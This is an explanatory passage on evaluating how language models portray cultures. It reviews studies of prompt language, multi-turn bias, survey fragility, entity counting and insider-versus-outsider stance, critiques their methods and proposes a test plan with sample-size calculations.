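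Asking questions in the local language can improve a model's access to local knowledge, but models handle many languages less well than English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates these two effects by comparing general questions with questions about local culture. Suppose that switching from English to Tamil lowers a model's score by 15 points on general questions but only 8 on questions about Tamil Nadu (these figures are invented). The model does worse in Tamil on both, but the 7-point difference reflects better access to local knowledge. Across 13 locales and about 80 models, the study found this advantage in nearly every setting, though the model's weaker command of the language often hid it.

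Better access to facts does not guarantee a better portrayal. In the study by Kazemi and colleagues, models writing in English about Indians made 51% of the characters male, close to the 47% in their direct answers. In Hindi the figure rose from 51% to 84%. Hindi grammar may explain some of this, because the word for "person" in the prompt is masculine and the verb agrees with it. But the male share also rose in Yoruba, which has no grammatical gender, from 39% to 72%. It showed no clear change in Hausa.

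When a prompt doesn't name a country, its language can also lead the model to assume one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives the example of a question about how to take blessings from elders before an auspicious task. DeepSeek-R1 described several cultures' customs when asked in English, Chinese norms when asked in Chinese, and Indian traditions when asked in Hindi.

An evaluator who tests in several languages should have someone translate the prompts back into the original language. Native speakers translated the prompts for Kazemi and colleagues, and the Yoruba version still contained a mix-up between "cook" and "police officer".

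### What the asker says about themselves

A sentence like "I live in Turkey" names a country and also presents the asker as an insider. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, separated the effect of such a sentence from that of the prompt's language. He gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, in English or the asker's language, with or without a sentence like "I am from India". Two model judges scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

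Across the nine countries other than the United States, prompts in the local language scored 3.94 on average without the country sentence and 3.74 with it. English prompts with the sentence scored 3.71. Adding the sentence therefore lowered the average score by 0.20, while switching from the local language to English with the sentence included lowered it by only 0.03. The audit also reports much larger effects for the country sentence, but those compare other countries with an American baseline, so they combine the effect of the sentence with differences between countries.

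The average effect of language is small, but it shifted some models' advice in opposite directions. When the country was stated, switching to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. An evaluator who tested only one of these models and assumed the others behaved the same way would have been wrong.

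Jeripity Venkata also found that the models gave Japanese askers more group-minded advice than Japanese survey answers suggest, and he attributes this to an outdated stereotype. He may be right, but his survey baseline puts Japan at the top of the scale for four of the ten dilemmas, so a model's advice on those can only match the baseline or fall below it.

Hinting at the asker's country works less well than stating it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, planted clues such as a French shop or phone number in a conversation, then asked about a temperature, distance or price in a picture. The models could name the asker's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they still often answered in the wrong units. Stating the country outright narrowed this gap between identifying the country and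 using its units for all but one model. With no clues, most models declined to guess where the asker was from, but one guessed the United States 94% of the time.

In all three studies, the asker's stated or implied country was also the culture in question. An outsider's introduction should have a different effect. "I'm from Ohio and I've been invited to a wedding in Chennai" indicates which customs need explaining and which comparisons would help, but it may also lead the model to emphasize whatever would seem strange in Ohio. An evaluator can test for this by asking the same questions with and without that sentence.

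### Follow-up questions and repeated samples

Someone planning a trip will usually ask a model more than one question. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko et al., 2026) tested how social bias appears over a conversation. For each of 240 stereotypes about groups defined by traits such as age, race and religion, one model played a user who asked about the topic without stating the stereotype, then followed up on what the tested model had just written. All six tested models produced more biased replies in these conversations than when asked a single direct question about a stereotype. In some conversations, the first biased reply came only after the fifth turn.

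The share of biased replies went up and down from turn to turn without a trend, so a longer conversation mostly gave the model more chances to produce a biased reply. A report that "40% of conversations contained a stereotype" therefore means little without the number of turns, and it should also give the share of replies that contained one.

An evaluator who wants several answers to the same question should start a new conversation for each. *B-score* (2025) compares asking a question 30 times separately with asking it 30 times in a row in one conversation. In the second case, the model has its earlier answers in context and can give a different one. If it named butter chicken first, it may name fish curry next, and the evaluator would credit it with variety that someone who asks only once never sees.

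### Why questionnaires are a weak instrument

Opinion surveys are a simple alternative because the model only has to choose from a list running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but the layout of the options can change its answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international polls that people in 15 countries had answered. They then changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or by having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the layout changes often moved a model's answers by more than that.

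They also tried an indirect approach, in which models rated pairs of job application letters rewritten to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied four things:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each one separately;
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points;
- whether the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach;
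- whether it had to give reasons before its rating.

Changing the number of points on the scale had small effects, at most 0.09 in the study's units. Asking for reasons shifted one preference, between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook, by 0.77. Some of these changes would affect people too. A career coach, for example, might reasonably judge a letter differently than an applicant would. Reversing a list also changed the models' answers, which is harder to justify.

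Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country did not make the method work. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. An automatically optimised prompt reduced it to about twice the gap between countries.

Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues obtained a ranking of 11 countries when they forced the model to prefer one country's people over another's, but GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time they added that option.

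Free-form answers also change with the wording of the request. In the scripts that Kazemi and colleagues collected, scores varied a good deal between five paraphrases of the same request, with an average standard deviation of 0.93 on a scale from −2 to 2, though some of that was ordinary variation between samples. An evaluator can average the results over several wordings. She could do the same with a survey, but it would still be about the model's values and would give her no description to check.

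### A test plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model's answers contain a particular fault, such as an unqualified claim about everyone in a country. The following plan assumes that the person asking is American.

1. Choose eight places: India, Tamil Nadu, Nigeria, Egypt, Japan, Brazil, Italy and the United States. Tamil Nadu is there to show whether the model distinguishes a state from its country. The United States is the home culture and serves as the control.
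2. Write 100 questions that make sense for all eight. Half are direct, such as what people eat on a working day. The other half are incidental tasks, such as a story, an itinerary or an interview. Ordinary life should get at least as much room as festivals, because a model can hardly avoid an exotic selection if every question is about a ceremony.
3. Write each question in two ways and collect two answers to each version, every time in a new conversation. This gives 400 answers per place and 3,200 per model.
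4. Keep everything else fixed. The prompts are in English, name the place and state that the asker is from Ohio.

Researchers need to ask about a second country as a control, because a model may generalise about everybody. If 60% of its answers about India contain sweeping statements and 55% of its answers about the United States do too, the model tends to generalise about both countries. If the American figure is 20%, the model is treating India differently.

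The margin of error depends on how the evaluator divides the 400 answers among questions. If the answers were unrelated and half of them had a fault, the usual 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or about 4.9 percentage points. But answers to the same question resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians therefore divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers to each question and *r* measures how alike they are. Jeripity Venkata found an *r* of 0.27 in his audit. That figure is adequate for planning, but it comes from scores for advice, so an evaluator should replace it with one from a pilot run.

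| Questions | Answers to each | Equivalent number of unrelated answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 65 | ±12.1 points |
| 50 | 8 | 138 | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 221 | ±6.6 points |

All three rows require 400 answers, so it is better to write more questions than to repeat a few. *Cultural Authenticity* used a similar design, with 85 prompt templates and five answers to each, for 425 answers per country and model. The same calculation would give a margin of about 6.9 points, or more if many of the templates are effectively the same question.

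The margin of error for the difference between India and the United States is about 9.3 points, though it is probably somewhat smaller in practice because both places get the same questions. The plan can therefore detect a difference of 20 points but not one of 5. The margin is also about 9.3 points for the direct questions alone and for the incidental tasks alone.

Smaller side runs can test the other choices, each changing one thing: using the local language instead of English, leaving out the sentence about Ohio, or asking four follow-up questions. A side run with 50 of the questions and two conversations per question has a margin of error of about 11 points for each place at any given turn, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one for Hindi scripts.

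These margins account only for chance variation in which questions and answers the evaluator got, and mistakes in labelling the answers add further error. At two minutes each, reading the 3,200 answers in the main run would take one person more than 100 hours, so she will probably use a model judge and check a sample by hand. She should also write down the plan before she sees any answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, since an evaluator who can choose the wording, language and scale afterwards can pick the combination that supports what she already believed.

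## Checking which parts of a culture the answer mentions

The evaluator can begin by listing what the 3,200 answers mention, but it is harder to decide what they should have mentioned. Some researchers compare a model's answers about one place with its answers about another, and some count how often the same few items appear. *Cultural Authenticity* compares the answers with what people in each country consider important.

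### Themes and missing places

Qadri and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, describe 50 cities. They collected ten answers to each of five prompts for each city, or 2,500 descriptions in total. Three raters marked the themes in every description, such as culture, economy, history and social issues, and a theme counted if at least two raters marked it. Culture included art, architecture, museums and language, and economy included business, growth and poverty.

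The raters found culture in 21.42% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less often than for Europe, North America or Latin America. They found economy in 19.96%, more often than for any other continent. The rankings of individual cities show a similar pattern. African and Asian cities made up about half of the 50 cities, but nine of the ten with the lowest scores for culture and two of the ten with the highest.

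These comparisons are between continents. Within the descriptions of African cities, culture was still slightly more common than economy. But one of the five prompts explicitly asked for a few paragraphs about the city's culture, and the replies to it made up a fifth of the descriptions. If the model followed that prompt, its replies to the other four hardly ever mentioned the culture of African cities.

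One description of Mogadishu names it as the capital of Somalia and goes straight on to the civil war. Qadri and colleagues liken this kind of one-sidedness to Adichie's single story. But a count of themes can't show whether the emphasis is unfair in a particular case, because an account of Lagos as a centre of trade and an account of its slums would both count as economy. Counting themes doesn't catch factual errors either. One description counted under economy treats Lagos as Nigeria's capital, which it has not been since 1991.

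In a second test, the researchers asked PaLM 2, the next version, for travel advice with prompts like "I like museums. Which city should I visit?" The prompts covered seven interests, including art, history and spiritual journeys. The researchers tried each interest in four settings, ranging from a bare question to an educational tutor, and collected ten answers for each combination, 280 in all. No answer named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, or any of the three Pacific island regions. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers and Western Europe in 41%.

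The average answer named cities in only two or three of the 22 regions, so we can't conclude anything from a single answer without an African city. The absence of whole regions from all 280 answers is better evidence, but it depends on the seven interests. Beaches were not among them, and including them might well have brought in the Caribbean. "Which city" is also an odd question to ask about Micronesia. The absence of Western Africa is harder to explain in these ways, since some 400 million people live there and it has several very large cities.

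A region can also appear often and still be portrayed narrowly. About 78 answers mentioned Northern Europe, and the city was always London. Paris made up 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. Each of these cities has less than a tenth of its region's population. The answers mentioned five different cities in Northern Africa, which Qadri and colleagues count as more variety, but the region appeared in only about eight answers.

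The traveller's interest, as stated in the prompt, also affected which cities the answers mentioned. European cities came up for nearly every interest. Southern Asia came up mostly when the traveller wanted a spiritual journey, and someone who likes museums would not learn from these answers that Delhi has museums. Varanasi, a Hindu pilgrimage city, accounted for 68% of the region's mentions. African cities appeared mainly for travellers who wanted "authentic places".

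### What the list should have looked like

Liu and colleagues require anyone who alleges erasure to describe a better alternative, which is difficult for travel advice. If every region had an equal share of the recommendations, the model would recommend Micronesia as often as Southern Europe. Shares based on population would favour India and China whatever the traveller liked. Shares based on the number of museums would probably favour Europe, which is part of what the researchers object to.

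Another option is to give people and models the same task. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and six models each picked a successful country and wrote about it. Eight percent of the people chose an African country, while Gemini 1.5 was the only model that ever did. Depending on the model, 57% to 100% of the choices were Asian countries, compared with 47% of the people's, so the models did not simply favour the West. But when asked to name ten Olympic swimmers, every model named fewer Asian swimmers than the people did. The direction of a model's bias in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

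A human baseline shows whether a model mentions a narrower range of things than people do. This addresses the objection that nobody else would have mentioned Ghana either. The baseline doesn't show that people's choices are fair, and the 8% figure for people may also be too low.

PaLM and PaLM 2 are several generations old, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models, but later work finds similar gaps. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) asked open models to recommend universities. Llama-3.1-8B's recommendations had the broadest coverage, at 48% of the world's countries, while Gemma's covered 17.4%. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) summarises research that found models over-represent destinations that are already popular, and name fewer places and give less detail for poorer countries. Those models are not the newest either, but the travel test is easy to repeat because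 it needs only 280 short answers and a list of the cities in them.

### Counting named things

Themes are a coarse measure, because an answer that mentions only butter chicken and one that describes the cooking of six Indian states both count as mentioning food. *MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead counts entities, which are particular named things such as a dish, a garment or a book. Its software finds the entities in a model's answers and links each one to its entry in Wikidata, a free database that gives every item a single identifier across languages. Answers in Tamil and English that both mention dosas therefore count as mentioning the same thing, without needing to be translated.

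Zhao and colleagues then calculate four measures. Granularity measures how much detail the answers contain, and diversity measures how wide a range of items they mention. If each of 500 answers about Indian food lists the same ten dishes, granularity is high but diversity is low, because the whole set contains only ten different items. Specificity measures whether the items belong to the culture, and consensus measures whether answers in different languages agree. The researchers tested seven models in 13 languages on six topics across 19 countries and regions, and the models generally did better in English.

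In one set of 500 answers, 499 named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Readers in any country differ more than that, although each answer may be correct and a person who saw only one would have no reason to complain.

A plain count of different items can miss this problem. If 499 of 500 answers named one book and the last named another, the count would be two, the same as if each book had appeared 250 times. Entropy distinguishes the two cases because it depends on how evenly the items occur. It is 1 bit for the even split and about 0.02 bits for the 499-to-1 split.

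*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) used entropy to measure variety in maths word problems that three models had adapted to other places, for instance by changing names and foods. Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. Each adapted problem could look suitably local, but the same names, foods and places recurred across the collection. The loss was concentrated in certain kinds of item. Many other kinds showed almost no change, though some had too few examples to show that variety had survived.

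The counts also depend on whether the evaluator repeats one question or asks many. *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole* (2026) uses "diversity" for the breadth of Haitian items across all the prompts and "variation" for differences between answers to the same prompt. To measure variation, the researchers collect ten answers to each prompt and divide the number of distinct answers by ten. A model can name a different dish for every occasion and still have no variation, if everyone who asks about breakfast, for example, gets the same answer.

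Counting entities has drawbacks too. A method that relies on Wikidata will miss a household dish that nobody has entered there, and such dishes are probably most common in the cultures that the web covers worst. An answer that lists 40 dishes also scores higher than one that names two and explains why a family eats them, though the second is closer to thick description.

### Comparing answers with what insiders find important

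*Cultural Authenticity* bases its standard on what people say about their own culture. Its data come from a survey of 5,629 adults in 13 countries, reported in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026). The comparison with models uses nine of those countries: Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

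1. People in each country described in their own words which "artifacts, practices or other attributes" of their culture they considered most important.
2. A language model sorted their replies into cultural facets, which are domains such as cuisine, architecture or religious rituals. Researchers checked 258 of the labelled replies and judged the labels 97% correct.
3. For each country, the researchers divided the number of labels for each facet by the total. The resulting list of 11 shares is the country's Cultural Importance Vector.
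4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each gave 425 answers about each country. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge and marked every answer, including its own, with a 1 for each facet the answer mentioned and a 0 for each facet it didn't.
5. The researchers added up the marks for each facet and divided by the total number of marks. This gives a Cultural Representation Vector for each model and country, which they compared with the people's vector.

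The people's vectors are very uneven. These are some of the shares, in percent:

| Facet | France | India | Italy | Japan | Average of nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and physical spaces | 35.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 45.2 |
| Social practices and customs | 10.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 14.2 |
| Cuisine | 14.3 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Religious rituals | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
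| Sports | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o matched people most closely in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini did in the other six countries. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest scores. GPT-4o and Claude tended to match people less well in countries that a published index rates as culturally further from the United States. Gemini showed no such trend. With only nine countries, one or two unusual ones could produce or hide a trend like this.

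All three models spread their mentions much more evenly over the facets than the people did. *Cultural Authenticity* calls this an "over-saturated" view of culture, in which an encyclopedic answer buries what matters most to insiders. That may be true, but the labelling may also have produced some of the difference. The instructions were to label each person's reply with the one category that fitted best, but to label every aspect mentioned in a model's answer. It is unclear whether the labelling model kept to one category per reply. In the published examples, an Italian who listed cooking, body language and education got three labels. But the published shares look like one label per person. Japan's 55.63% for architecture, for example, matches 178 of the 320 Japanese respondents. If so, the shares leave out the other things that people listed, while a model's answer counts for everything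 it mentions.

The length of the answers also affects these shares. Most of the published human replies are a phrase or a sentence, but many of the prompts asked the models for a full description, and some asked for everything the model knew about the country. Suppose an average answer mentions *k* facets. A facet that appears in every answer then has a share of 1/*k*, the highest share possible. To give architecture the 55.63% it has among Japanese respondents, a model would have to mention fewer than 1.8 facets per answer on average. An informative description of Japan would have to mention more than that, so models score lower under this method for answering fully.

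A fairer comparison would ask the models the same survey question, request replies as short as the people's, and label both sets of replies under the same instructions. If the models' vectors were still much flatter, the explanation about encyclopedic answers would be more convincing.

### Why the models' errors look alike

*Cultural Authenticity* found that the errors of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude were strongly correlated. For each model, the researchers subtracted the people's share from the model's share for every country and facet, which gave 99 errors per model. They then correlated the errors of each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations were 0.971 for Gemini and GPT-4o, 0.977 for Gemini and Claude, and 0.968 for GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers conclude that the models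 share a bias from their training data and that switching between them would hardly help.

The trouble is that both sets of errors contain the same human vector with a minus sign in front. If the people's shares are very uneven and the models' shares are nearly flat, most of each error comes from the people's side, and the errors will correlate whatever the models do. A small invented example with six facets shows this:

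| | Architecture | Customs | Each of four other facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Error of A | −0.25 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| Error of B | −0.29 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

Model A mentions architecture most and Model B mentions customs most. The shares of mentions they give to each part of a culture have a correlation of −0.2, so the parts one model mentions more tend slightly to be those the other mentions less. Their errors have a correlation of 0.99.

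A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the published figures. If two models' shares are unrelated to each other and to the people's, the expected correlation between their errors is *H* / (*H* + *M*), where *H* is the variance of the people's shares and *M* is the variance of each model's shares. The nine-country averages for the people have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so *H* is about 145. Two models with no emphasis in common would therefore reach a correlation of 0.97 if both stayed close to an even split, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

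The three models may still resemble each other. Correlating their vectors directly would test this better, preferably after subtracting each facet's average across countries, so that mentioning food for every country doesn't count as agreement about Italy. The error correlations show that all three models are far from the survey in much the same way, so switching between them would do little to improve the match. Testing whether shared training data is the reason would take a different kind of test.

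### The tourist gaze and the insiders' own sights

*Cultural Authenticity* suggests that the models may have a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for how visitors fix on whatever is extraordinary and easy to consume, and overlook ordinary life. This description fits the incense answer well, but the study's data support it less well, because an answer that covers every facet about equally isn't fixed on any of them.

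The people who named the sights were mostly insiders. Italians wrote of the Colosseum, the Leaning Tower of Pisa and the Vatican Museums, and an Indonesian named the Borobudur temple. *Cultural Authenticity* describes the insiders as prioritizing a culture's private, "back stage" side, but nearly half of their labels were for buildings and other places. The question mentions artifacts first, which may have contributed to this.

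Some of those buildings also have religious meaning. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, which stands where a Hindu crowd tore down a mosque in 1992, and a Japanese respondent answered "shrines and temples". Both answers were labelled architecture. In a separate question, van Liemt and colleagues asked people to choose the three social identities most important to their culture from a list of 19, and "religion or tradition" came first at 48%. Religious rituals have an average share of only 3.4% in the vectors. The two questions measure different things, but anyone who read only the vectors would badly underestimate how much religion matters to these people.

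The vectors are also a poor guide to what an answer for an outsider should cover. For India, cuisine has a share of only 1.4% and sports has none, so an answer that followed the vectors would give about half its space to buildings, barely mention food and leave out cricket. People who name what is most important to their culture have no reason to include what a visitor needs to know to have dinner in Chennai.

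The respondents also don't represent everyone in their country. The Indian survey was in English, which most Indians don't speak, and the Indonesian sample had nobody over 44. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that national averages can erase minorities and "create new, data-driven stereotypes".

In every country surveyed, more than a fifth of respondents said that parts of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools. In India, 39% said this, while another 39% said that nothing should be off limits. Respondents who wanted parts left out often named religious practices and symbols, and one Nigerian wrote "prayers". An answer that omitted these parts would score lower on a count of facets, even though some people from that culture wanted them omitted.

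People also describe their own culture in clichés. Asked what was most important in French culture, one French respondent wrote "the baguette, the beret and snails". Another listed bread, wine and cheese, the beret and the striped sailor's top, a moustache for men, and a complaining tone of voice. They may have been joking, or giving the answers they thought were expected in a foreign-sounding survey. If a model gave an outsider either list, its answer would match a real French person's, but the outsider would still get a stereotype of France.

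## Checking whether the model speaks as an insider or an outsider

An answer can cover the right parts of a culture and still describe its people as an outsider would. "They take off their shoes at the door" and "we take off our shoes at the door" report the same habit, but the second speaker claims to belong to the group. Two research projects have measured this difference. An older distinction from anthropology makes their results easier to interpret, though people often confuse the two distinctions.

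### Emic and etic

The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words "emic" and "etic" in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics classifies the sounds of all languages in one system, while phonemics identifies which differences between sounds matter to the speakers of a particular language. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) illustrate this in *Emic and etic* with the English "r". A Scot and a Londoner pronounce it differently in "great", but English speakers hear the same word. The difference between "r" and "l" does matter to them, because it distinguishes "rip" from "lip".

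Pike applied the same idea to all human behaviour. An etic description uses categories a researcher devised in advance for comparing cultures. An emic description uses the distinctions members of the culture treat as significant. In one of his examples, the members of a family are eating together in the morning, but calling the meal breakfast requires their own culture's categories.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris gave more weight to the etic side. Farmers in southern India said that they fed male and female calves alike, and that the male calves died because they were weaker. Hindu tradition forbade the farmers to slaughter cattle, and they had no use for male draught animals. Harris argued from the death rates that they were starving the males by pulling them away from their mothers' teats. In *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, Harris (1976) rejects ranking either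 the emic or the etic view as more real, though he thinks they differ in how much they explain.

An outsider can give an emic account, for example by reporting the reasons many Hindu families have for keeping shoes out of the kitchen. Mostowlansky and Rota quote a scholar of religion for whom the distinction between emic and etic concerns "how, rather than by whom" people construct knowledge. Insiders can also give the kind of economic explanation that Harris preferred, such as "We eat little meat because it costs too much here." A language model can therefore give insiders' reasons without pretending to be an insider.

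Being an insider is also a matter of degree. In *Insiders and Outsiders*, Merton (1972) examined the claim that only members of a group can really know it, and the opposing claim that only detached outsiders can. He found both inadequate because they rest on a single group membership, and everyone has several. A Brahmin from Chennai is an insider to some of the city's weddings but may know very little about what a Dalit family in the next street eats.

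### Interviews in ten countries

*InsideOut* tests whether a model speaks as an insider or an outsider by having it play a reporter who interviews a local person about their culture. The model writes the whole script, including the replies. Four prompt templates, combined with different names, ages and occupations, give 400 prompts for each of ten countries, or 4,000 total. An interview suits this test because the reporter's questions show what she already knows. In the published examples, the reporter asks Americans about personal choice and self-reflection, and asks Chinese and Pakistani interviewees about tradition and its conflict with modern life.

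A model judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then decided whether the interviewer's language suggested someone from outside the interviewee's culture. To check the judge, two college students labelled 100 of the scripts. Even though they were looking for stance, the students often disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the judge included, it was 0.53. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers picked o4-mini for scoring best of seven candidates against these same students.

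The study calculates three measures from the judge's labels:

- **Cultural Externality Percentage (CEP)** is the share of a country's scripts in which the interviewer sounds like an outsider: CEP = 100 × outsider scripts / all scripts.
- **Cultural Perspective Deviation (CPD)** is the standard deviation of the CEPs across the *n* countries: CPD = √[Σ(CEP − mean CEP)² / (*n* − 1)]. The printed formula divides by *n*, but the published results match *n* − 1.
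- **Cultural Alignment Gap (CAG)** is the distance between the American CEP and the average CEP of the other nine countries: CAG = |CEP of the US − mean CEP of the others|.

These are some of the CEPs, in percent:

| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea | Average of the nine other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 72.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 39.5 | 48.9 | 94.0 | 54.7 |
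| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 20.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 86.6 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 79.2 | 60.2 |

For GPT-4o, the CAG is |6.5 − 58.2|, or about 51.7 points. The CPD is 18.9, and the United States alone accounts for two thirds of the squared deviations behind it. Without the United States, the CPD would be about 10. Both measures therefore mostly reflect the difference between American scripts and all the others.

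All five models show this difference, and it is large. But the study's claim that models "default" to an outsider stance outside the United States is too strong, because on average they take that stance in only a little over half of the scripts, and in about half or less for China. The low CEPs for India from Mistral and Qwen also look unstable. In a later run on a random sample of the prompts, they were 41% and 47%, a bigger change than sampling alone would easily explain.

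The United States is also the only Western country of the ten. The others are China, Pakistan, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Zambia, Mexico, Cuba, Papua New Guinea and India. Without a country such as France or Australia for comparison, the results can't show whether the models speak as insiders of the United States specifically, of rich countries or of the West.

The prompts don't specify the reporter's nationality, which may matter more. They are in English, and one of them casts the model as "a news correspondent" covering, for example, Cuban cultures in Cuba. A model could reasonably write this role as a foreign correspondent for an English-language newspaper, who would be an outsider in Havana. In the American scripts, the same interpretation makes the reporter an American, and therefore an insider. This explains some of the gap but doesn't excuse it, because the scripts still treat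 reporters as coming from one place and the people they write about as coming from another.

### Distinctive words

*InsideOut* also lists the words that set each country's scripts apart. The method compares how often a word occurs in one country's scripts with how often it occurs in the rest, and gives less weight to differences that rest on few occurrences. This is a selection for the six countries published:

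| Country | Some of its distinctive words |
|---|---|
| United States | inclusion, individualism, immigrants, systemic, jazz, California |
| China | Confucianism, filial, piety, dragon, lantern, dynasty |
| Pakistan | prophet, devotion, sacrifice, miniature, truck, kebabs |
| Papua New Guinea | tribes, headdresses, feathers, shells, kinship, ceremonial |
| Russia | ballet, Soviet, Orthodox, winter, swan, pancakes |
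| Zambia | initiation, beadwork, healers, proverbs, king, maize |

In these scripts, Americans have social debates, while Zambians and Papua New Guineans mostly have ceremonies and crafts. A separate list of each country's most probable words shows a similar pattern. "Traditional" appears for all six other countries shown but not for the United States, which has "think" instead. The study treats "think" as a sign of introspection, but it could come from people saying "I think".

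These words are better evidence of which topics the scripts include than of whether the model speaks as an insider or an outsider. They come from the interviewees' replies as well as the reporter's questions, and a Zambian reporter could ask a Zambian about beadwork. A word can also be distinctive without being common. "Jazz" is as much of a cliché as "ballet", so the contrast is in the words about ideas, and only the American list has more than a few of those.

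### Repairs that increased the distance

*InsideOut* considers two explanations for the gap. One is that the models know too little about other countries, in which case more information should reduce the gap. The study gave GPT-4o the five most relevant passages from a small collection of Wikipedia or Reddit texts before it wrote, but neither source reduced the gap in this preliminary test.

The other explanation was that models don't apply standards of fair interviewing unless someone reminds them. The researchers tried four ways of doing so:

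1. They added ten guidelines to the prompt, such as asking whether a tradition varies by region.
2. They had the model criticise its own script and revise it.
3. They had one copy of the model criticise the script and another rewrite it.
4. They had GPT-4o go through up to three rounds of criticism, planning and rewriting.

All four narrowed the gap on average. Averaged over the five models, the critic and rewriter reduced the CPD by 59.7% and the CAG by 62.5%. The planning method, which the study reports only for GPT-4o, reduced both by about 77%. But the CEPs behind these averages show how the gap closed:

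| Model and repair | US before | US after | Other nine before | Other nine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, critic and rewriter | 13.0 | 65.2 | 55.9 | 87.4 |
| Mistral, critic and rewriter | 4.9 | 52.2 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek, critic and rewriter | 30.2 | 64.1 | 58.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen, critic and rewriter | 4.3 | 81.8 | 59.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o, critic and rewriter | 0 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 87.4 |
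| GPT-4o, planning | 0 | 80.4 | 60.6 | 92.9 |

Under the repairs, the models moved away from every country, including Zambia and China. They moved most from the United States, where they had started out closest. Only Papua New Guinea's scripts ever became less outsider-like under a repair, and only Mistral's did so by more than a fraction of a point. Externality went up, although one chart caption in the study describes the methods as "reducing externality".

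The repairs made the model speak as an outsider because their instructions called for it. One guideline suggests the question "How would you explain this custom to someone unfamiliar with it?", and the planning method treats "insider positioning" as a fault to remove. In a published example, GPT-4o's reporter talks to Henry, a 50-year-old American writer, and mentions Thanksgiving as something everybody knows. After two rewrites, the reporter asks him how he would explain Thanksgiving to somebody who had never heard of it.

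CPD and CAG don't show whether a model writes as an insider or an outsider. A model that wrote every script from either stance would get a perfect score of zero on both. This is consistent with the study's definition of fairness, which is taking the same stance towards every culture. The differences also have to shrink as all the CEPs approach 100%, because no CEP can go higher. Anyone who reports these two measures should include the CEPs.

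This part of the study used at most 50 scripts per country, so a figure such as 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The ranking of the repairs is therefore uncertain, but a rise from 0% to 80% is clearly not due to chance.

Some of the rewriting improved the scripts in ways the measures don't capture. In an interview about Obon, a Japanese festival, the critic had the reporter ask whether people celebrate it in every region and how it has changed, which are good questions for either a Japanese or a foreign reporter.

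### Stance in answers to Reddit questions

An interview script is a small piece of fiction, and most people who ask about a culture want a direct answer. Pawar and colleagues studied stance in answers of that kind. Their collection, SQUARE, contains about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums linked to India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three open models answered each question: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. A scoring system called FRANZ then used model judges to label four properties of every answer:

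- whether it takes an insider or an outsider stance;
- whether it generalises about a cultural group;
- whether it contains any of nine human-like cues, such as emotions, empathy or a personal history;
- whether it follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which call for contributions that are truthful, sufficiently informative, relevant and clear.

The questions are real, but many are not ones an outsider would ask. More than half come from Indian forums, including forums on tax and skincare, where Indians presumably ask each other for advice. Questions from forums such as AskARussian are closer to what someone curious about another country would ask.

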